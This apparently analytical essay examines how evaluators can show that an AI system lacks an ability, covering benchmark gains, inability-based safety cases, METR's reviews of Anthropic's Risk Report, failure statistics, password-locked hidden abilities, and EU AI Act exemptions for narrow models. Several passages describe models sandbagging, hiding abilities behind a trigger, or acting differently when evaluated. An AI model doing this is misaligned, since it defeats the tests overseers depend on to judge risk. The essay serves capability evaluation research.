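Some tests seemed to show that general-purpose models lacked certain abilities. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, gives a system unfamiliar interactive puzzles and leaves it to work out what to do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while leading models scored below 1%. By the definition used here, those models showed no competence at the task.

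In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Scores rose from almost nothing to most of the available points in eight months.

GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a version of the setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a gain of almost 30 percentage points from changing how the test was presented. An assessor who had seen only the standard result could have wrongly concluded that the model could not do nearly a third of the test.

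The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on less artificial tasks. They are given freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the index measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. About 13 months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), about twice the score of its previous model, Claude Opus 5.5, which was about 21%.

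People often say "AI models cannot do this" based on a few current models. In these histories, that broad statement stopped being true, but the histories don't show that any one model changed. The models that failed ARC-AGI-3 in March might still fail it now, and Drexler's claim was about fixed systems. The scores also don't show whether the ability was latent in the March models.

Both tests measured abilities that developers had good reason to want, and ARC-AGI-3 became a target as soon as it was public. Abilities that developers don't work to improve could stay missing for much longer. One candidate is learning from experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark, based on a complex board game, that tests whether models improve by playing repeatedly, and models struggled to do so at the time. But publishing a benchmark tends to attract effort to improve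 the ability it tests, so it is difficult to observe an ability that stays missing.

### The bounds that remain

Some limits follow from the theoretical arguments made earlier and apply to any system, however broad its training and however well it does on benchmarks.

A model cannot know a fact that cannot be inferred from its training data and that nobody has supplied since. This covers events after its training cutoff, private records and anything that was never written down. The model can guess from general patterns, but however intelligent it is, it cannot know the result of a blood test that a patient had yesterday.

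Retrieval, which means looking up documents and adding them to the model's input, loosens this limit. If *V* is the fact in question, the total information available to the model is

$$I(V;D_{\text{train}},D_{\text{tool}})=I(V;D_{\text{train}})+I(V;D_{\text{tool}}\mid D_{\text{train}})$$

The first term on the right is the information about the fact in the training data, and the second is the information the tool adds. For yesterday's blood test, the first term is close to zero, but the second can account for the whole answer if the model can open the patient's file. O'Brien and colleagues saw this when their filtered models answered questions on the missing biology after reading a relevant passage. A developer who relies on a model not knowing certain facts therefore has to control what it can look up as well as what it is trained on.

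Missing sensors and outputs also limit what a model can do. A model that accepts only text and pictures cannot hear an engine misfiring, and one that returns only text cannot tighten a bolt. Engineers can add a microphone and software that turns the sound into a picture or a description, or connect the model's text output to a machine. People can also do the sensing and acting for the model. Claude had no radio link to Mars, so engineers sent its route to the rover.

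Some tasks leave less time to respond. A robot controller as slow as VLM2VLA could not correct a skid, however much it had learned about skidding. But a general model that can program could write a small, fast controller in advance to do the steering. The ability would then belong to the model and its tools together, because the model wrote the controller but is too slow to steer without it.

Writing out intermediate steps loosens the limit on a model's computation, and so does running ordinary programs, which do arithmetic far faster and more accurately than the network. Running many copies at once helps with problems that divide into parts. Some problems are still too large. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a machine that checked a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A model could still break the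 encryption if it found a flaw in the cipher or talked someone into revealing the key.

As these examples show, a model's limits depend on which tools, documents, people and computing resources it can use, and for how long. A claim that a model "cannot" do something is incomplete without those details.

### Safe because it cannot do the harm

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm, even if it tried to or someone tried to use it that way. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper distinguishes inability arguments from arguments that outside controls would prevent the harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause it, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for the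 model.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for one kind of harm, cyberattacks. The developer first describes how a model could contribute to unacceptable damage, such as by helping an unskilled attacker. For each of these harmful tasks, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any model capable of the harmful task could also do. The developer then decides how to run the tests, including which tools the model gets and how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. If the model fails the proxy tasks under those conditions, the developer concludes that it cannot do the harmful task.

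This argument is most likely to fail at two steps. The list of ways to cause harm has to be complete, because a model that cannot take one route may take another. The harm must also require the ability that the proxy measures. That is often a safe assumption for humans, since someone who cannot find a simple software flaw is unlikely to find a subtle one. But if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that AI skills are uneven, a model might fail the easier task because of some quirk and still manage the harder one.

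In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic used an inability argument as part of a larger assessment of whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Its first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without being noticed. Other claims concerned the models' behaviour in alignment tests and the monitoring of their use inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believed, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

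Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

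A simple calculation shows what it means for inability to bear so much of the weight. If a harm requires a certain ability, then

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{able})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{able})$$

Suppose assessors put the chance that a model has the ability at 2%. If safeguards would stop 95% of the possible harm, the overall risk is 0.1%. If nobody can say how well the safeguards work, the assessors can only be sure that the risk is no more than 2%. When a new model raises the chance of the ability to 50%, the risk with the 95% safeguards rises to 2.5%, but with safeguards of unknown quality it could be as high as 50%. These numbers are invented, but whenever inability is the only part of the case that assessors trust, they can only be sure that the risk is no higher than the chance that the model has the ability.

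In June, METR (2026) had already tried to get a quick upper bound on the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that the report covered, by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and the tasks were too easy to provide a bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. It relied on other evidence, including the trend across earlier models, some misread instructions on difficult tasks, and poor prioritisation in a more open-ended research task. The judgement is reasonable, but this evidence is weaker than a failed test would have been.

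By November, METR had reviewed another part of the August report with much more access to Anthropic's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models had been low as of mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research. Assessors can therefore agree that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe but disagree about whether it has reached an early-warning threshold.

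Inability arguments are worth using where they work. If a model could not do the harm, its developer does not need to know what goals it has or whether it would behave the same way when nobody was watching. The argument also covers misuse. If a model has no useful knowledge of how to make a weapon, a criminal who gets past its filters gains nothing from it. Safeguards and training for good behaviour cannot be relied on in the same way against someone who steals the weights and retrains the model, although the inability would also have to survive retraining.

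The main objection is that a capable model can score poorly on tests. A better setup may raise the score, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's report lists sandbagging among the ways its models could cause harm, and says that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. If a model can tell that it is being tested and performs below its ability, the inability argument still depends on trusting the model. Even when a model tries its best, failure is weak evidence of inability if testers made only a few attempts.

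Evidence that a model lacks an ability is more dependable if developers can also explain why it lacks it. If they filtered a subject out of the model's training data and gave it no way to look the subject up, a model that fails every question about it probably lacks the knowledge. If the subject was not filtered out, a model that fails the same questions may only need a better prompt. Developers can rarely offer such an explanation for skills such as hacking or AI research, because these draw on the same programming and reasoning that make a general-purpose model worth selling. Filtering out that knowledge would ruin the product, so developers have little besides test results to show that a model lacks these skills, and they have to repeat the tests for each new model.

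## How to show that a competence is absent

When developers say that a system lacks an ability, they usually mean that it failed some tests. Repeated failures are evidence about how the system will perform in ordinary use, but they are weak evidence about whether the ability is latent. Developers can also measure how much training it takes to produce the ability, or examine what went into the system during its development. For abilities far from the system's task, the way it was developed is often better evidence than any test.

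### Counting failures

Suppose that a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system fails all 300 trials, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million consecutive failures.

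Short tests often miss rare successes. If a system succeeds 1% of the time, about 37% of testers who try it 100 times will see only failures. Even 300 failures in a row may not be enough evidence if many people will use the system, because the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, another tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success in 300 tries, and a service that received 100,000 such requests a day could produce about 1,000 successes daily.

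A model with no knowledge of a subject will still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If a model answers 75 of 300 four-option questions correctly, the average result of guessing, its true accuracy could still be about 29%. That is roughly the accuracy of a model that knows one answer in twenty and guesses the rest. Open-ended questions are better for showing absence because guessing rarely works on them.

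The bound also applies only to inputs like the ones the testers sampled, but a competence is absent in use only if no input elicits it. A model might, for example, write working programs only when the prompt starts with a particular six-letter password. There are about 309 million possible passwords, so 300 random guesses have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. The model would fail practically every test, even though someone who knew the password could get a working program every time.

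### Looking for hidden abilities

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained language models with locks of this kind to find out which methods could recover the hidden abilities. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered them, but steering the models' internal activity did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from models locked with the researchers' own new method. *The Elicitation Game* therefore recommends fine-tuning, where possible, to make tests of ability more trustworthy.

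The researchers had hidden the abilities themselves, so they knew that a failure to find one was the fault of the method. Other testers could use a locked model to check their own methods. If their prompts can't bring out an ability that they know is there, their failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. But a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one that has simply never been useful.

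Fine-tuning carries the opposite risk. A large network can learn many skills with enough training, so testers might teach a model the ability they were looking for and conclude that the model already had it.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

The amount of training needed can help distinguish an absent competence from one that is present but not elicited. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters in each model. Training just 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across different kinds of task and models of different sizes and families.

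At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 3,200 bits. Matching 1,000 English words with their Spanish equivalents takes about 8,500 bits when the spellings give no clues. If training 100 parameters enabled a model to match them all, most of the vocabulary must have been in the model already. Ten thousand parameters could hold 320,000 bits, enough for a small program, so recovering an ability by training that many is weaker evidence that the ability was already there.

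The number of parameters sets only an upper limit on what a model learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to estimate the amount itself. Before training the model on each example, they record the probability it gives to the right answer and convert this into bits. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2, and certainty costs nothing. They add up these costs over the first pass through the data, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

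$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)}\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here *p*<sub>*i*−1</sub>(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability the model assigns to the right answer *y<sub>i</sub>* to question *x<sub>i</sub>* after training on the previous examples, and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The result, called the excess description length (EDL), is roughly the amount of information from the training data that helps the model with new questions.

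Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. A model that knows nothing needs 2 bits per question, and after training it needs 0.1. If it reaches that level after five questions, its EDL is 5 × (2 − 0.1) = 9.5 bits. If it needs 600 questions, at an average of 1.5 bits each, its EDL is 600 × (1.5 − 0.1) = 840 bits. The model starts and finishes with the same scores in both cases, so tests before and after training would not distinguish them. If the answers are random, the EDL is about zero, even for a model that memorises all of them, because the memorised answers don't help it with new questions.

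A single example can bring out a latent ability because it may only need to show which ability the task requires. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". A model that can already add needs an example only to identify which kind of answer the user wants.

Teaching usually takes longer because the model has to encounter every part of a skill. If a skill depends on 100 separate facts and each example contains one at random, the model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. Until then, it keeps failing on questions about the missing facts. The EDL per example can therefore rise at first as examples are added when a model is learning a new ability, whereas for a latent ability it falls from the start. Learning the required answer format can obscure this pattern, so Donoway and colleagues recommend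 measuring only the answer itself.

Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that bringing out knowledge a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. To check that earlier knowledge was the cause, Donoway and colleagues first taught some models a skill that a later task required, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols. They report that this reduced the information needed for the later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

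However, the measure has no universal cut-off. Its value depends on the training method, and some skills are so simple that teaching them from scratch takes few bits. Testers therefore still need to compare the model with an untrained copy that gets the same training.

| Training the tested model needs | Training an untrained copy needs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Much | The ability was latent |
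| Little | Little | The skill is easy, and the training taught it |
| Much | Even more | The ability was absent, but the model had a head start |
| Much | Just as much | The ability was absent, and the model had no head start |

In Rothermel and colleagues' experiment, for example, a copy of the language network with random weights read digits almost as well as the frozen original. Without that control, the original would have seemed to have a latent ability to read digits.

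Comparison with an untrained network can still mislead testers when the task is in words, because the untrained network has to learn to read first. The tested model might then need far fewer examples just because it already understands the questions. A better comparison is with a model that had similar general training but was not trained on the subject, such as those O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. Training one costs about as much as training the original model, so few developers will do it just for a test.

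### Examining how the system was made

Developers can search a system's training data to find out whether the system could have learned an ability. A random sample is a poor substitute for a full search. If 1,000 randomly chosen documents contain nothing about route planning, the 3/*n* rule shows only that documents about route planning probably make up less than 0.3% of the collection. A collection of 100 million documents could still contain up to 300,000 of them, and an ability can come from a share that small, as Shao and colleagues found with translation.

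A computer can search the whole collection, but a keyword search will miss documents that use different words. Developers can estimate how many it misses by first adding a few hundred relevant documents to the collection, then counting how many of them the search finds.

Researchers also need a list of the system's components and where each came from. A product may include a prompt rewriter, a search tool or software that chooses among several models. When Tong and colleagues switched off the rewriter in Wan 2.5, the product could no longer do school mathematics, although the video generator had not changed. If a component started from somebody else's trained weights, researchers have to search the data behind those weights too. If its developers trained it from scratch to imitate a larger model, it could learn only what the larger model's outputs revealed.

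An inspector should also find out where the system's outputs go and how much information they can carry. A list of coordinates does nothing if a person only reads it on a screen, but it can move a vehicle if other software uses it to steer.

For distant abilities, evidence about how a system was trained is often much stronger than a test. Suppose a system with some ability would show it in 1% of tries. Three hundred failures would then reduce the odds that the system has the ability about twentyfold. By contrast, if an unrelated skill takes 100 bits to describe, the chance that training produced it by accident is only about one in 10<sup>30</sup> before any testing. And if an ability depends on facts the system never received, no prompt can bring it out, including prompts testers wouldn't think of.

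For abilities close to the task, testing is usually better than reasoning from the training data. Nobody could have worked out from that data alone how well Google's network would translate Portuguese into Spanish.

Reasoning from a system's origin is only as reliable as the records of that origin. In general,

$$P(\text{able}) \le P(\text{records wrong}) + P(\text{able}\mid\text{records right})$$

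If there is a 2% chance that a supplier secretly started from a general-purpose model, the chance that the system has an ability far from its task could be nearly 2%, no matter how small the last term is.

Tests can help check records that describe a system as a dedicated translator, and they don't have to involve the ability in question. Testers can ask for almost anything that a general-purpose model can do and a dedicated translator can't, such as a sum, a capital city or a rhyme. Any sensible answer would be a reason to doubt the records. Google Translate's users did something similar when they got answers from Advanced mode but only translations from Classic.

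### A translator suspected of planning routes

Suppose a company suspects that its English-to-Spanish translation system can also plan routes. The system could be a dedicated network trained from random weights on paired sentences, or a general-purpose model that a supplier fine-tuned on the same sentences. The results in this example are invented, but they are roughly what we would expect from earlier experiments.

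The company first has to decide what would count as planning a route. It writes maps as text, each describing twenty towns and the lengths of the roads between them, and asks for the shortest route from one town to another. A trivial method, such as always taking the shortest road out of town, will sometimes find the answer by luck, so the company keeps only the maps on which that method fails.

An evaluator gives each of two systems 300 maps, asks for a route on each, and gets back only Spanish translations of the question. The evaluator can be 95% confident that each system's success rate on such requests is below about 1%. But the test doesn't distinguish the two systems, and it is poor evidence about their ability to find a route, because neither produced one, right or wrong.

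The company then tries 2,000 reworded requests, some with examples of solved maps. The dedicated network translates them all. The fine-tuned model translates nearly all of them but answers four with the shortest route. The company confirms that the wording of those four also works on new maps, so the fine-tuned model has the ability and can use it. If all 2,000 requests had failed, the ability could still have been latent.

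Next, the company trains both systems on solved maps, along with an untrained copy of each. The dedicated network needs 200,000 maps to solve 80% of new ones, and its untrained copy needs 250,000. The fine-tuned model needs 40, while its untrained copy has not reached 80% after a million. The dedicated network therefore lacked the ability, though its earlier training helped a little, perhaps because it could already handle place names and numbers. The fine-tuned model had most of what it needed before it saw any solved maps. Its ability to read English can't explain this advantage, because the dedicated network could read English too.

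A search of the paired sentences finds travel guides and driving directions. In all of them, somebody had already chosen the route, so a system could translate them well without comparing routes. The dedicated network has no other components and writes its translation directly, so it has no intermediate steps in which to compare them.

The same search gives the same result for the fine-tuned model, but the result is misleading because the general-purpose model it was built from had already learned from textbooks on algorithms and from programs that find shortest routes. The company can't search that earlier data unless the supplier provides it. If the company had time for only one check, it should have asked where the weights came from, because it could have predicted most of the other results from the answer.

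### Narrow models in European law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. They must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the EU's executive presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. For many language models, the number of operations is approximately

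$$C \approx 6PD$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for generality. By this formula, training talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, takes about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, only a fifth of the threshold, even though it can discuss a wide range of subjects. The Commission therefore counts a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and excludes a model above it that can competently do only a narrow set.

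One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations specifically to transcribe speech. It generates text and its training compute is ten times the threshold, but it is exempt if transcription is all it can do competently. The Commission applies the same reasoning to models that read text aloud, sharpen images or write songs. Chess and weather models usually fall outside the presumption because they don't generate language or pictures from text.

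To qualify for this exemption, a model has to lack other competences, but the guidelines don't specify what lacking them means. A model that "can only" transcribe might be one that does nothing else in ordinary use, or one that could not do anything else even after brief training. The difference matters a great deal if the transcriber is a fine-tuned general-purpose model, but little if it was trained from random weights on recordings and transcripts, because it would then probably lack distant abilities in both senses. The guidelines don't set a test either, although the Commission may use benchmarks in future.

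Suppose a company turns its own general-purpose model into a transcriber. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so on this reading the transcriber is still the general-purpose model. The Commission had also said earlier that a model can remain general-purpose after fine-tuning has made it particularly good at one task. The company could argue that specialisation had removed the other abilities, but poor scores alone would be weak evidence of this. Stronger evidence would be that the model needed as much retraining to regain those abilities as a comparable model that had never had them needed to learn them.

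The rules are different if another company does the fine-tuning. As a rough guide, that company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens of transcribed speech would take about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>, roughly one five-hundredth of the threshold. The second company would not have to prove that its transcriber was narrow, and the original developer would remain responsible for the general-purpose model.

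For fine-tuned models, the outcome depends more on who made the changes and how much computation they used than on what the resulting model can do. Origin is sensible evidence, but the one-third rule is a crude measure of it. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter a model significantly, but much smaller changes can too. Training a few thousand parameters can bring out an ability, and ordinary robot training left some models unable to answer simple questions about pictures.

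The exemption also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is really narrow, because a company whose model is exempt doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's training content. Regulators could ask for evidence of the model's origin before accepting that the exemption applies.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and so poses a "systemic risk". Its provider can dispute this with evidence such as benchmark results, which amounts to a legal version of an inability argument. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the classification, so a filter that blocks an ability doesn't count as evidence that the ability is absent.

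Another part of the Act avoids the problem by classifying systems by the use their providers intend. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026). Instructions and advertisements are easier to check than abilities, but they aren't evidence of what a system can't do.

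The guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026, but the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office in charge has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. Disputes over whether a model is narrow may therefore be settled privately, without a published decision that others could learn from.

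### A proposal to favour narrow systems

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes rules that would give companies a much stronger reason to show that their systems are limited. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from it, and specialised systems would face lighter oversight. Aguirre wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three properties.

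The proposal assumes that regulators can tell which systems are narrow. Aguirre defines narrow AI as AI that developers deliberately train for one task or a small set of tasks, that needs retraining for new tasks, and that has a narrow range of abilities. A chess network has all of these features, but a fine-tuned general-purpose model may have only some of them. It may do only one thing in ordinary use but need just a few examples, or a better prompt, to do something else. To exclude such a model under this definition, regulators would have to ask how much retraining it needs for a new task, or where its weights came from.

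Legal protection for narrow systems would also give companies a reason not to look for latent abilities, since they could lose the protection if they found one. Regulators could counter this by protecting only companies that disclose where a system's weights came from and let outsiders try to retrain it.

Even a reliably narrow system can be dangerous at its own task. A program that only finds flaws in software could do a lot of damage without knowing anything about chemistry or politics. Besides narrowness, Aguirre calls for hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI systems, which regulators could enforce without deciding what any particular system is unable to do.
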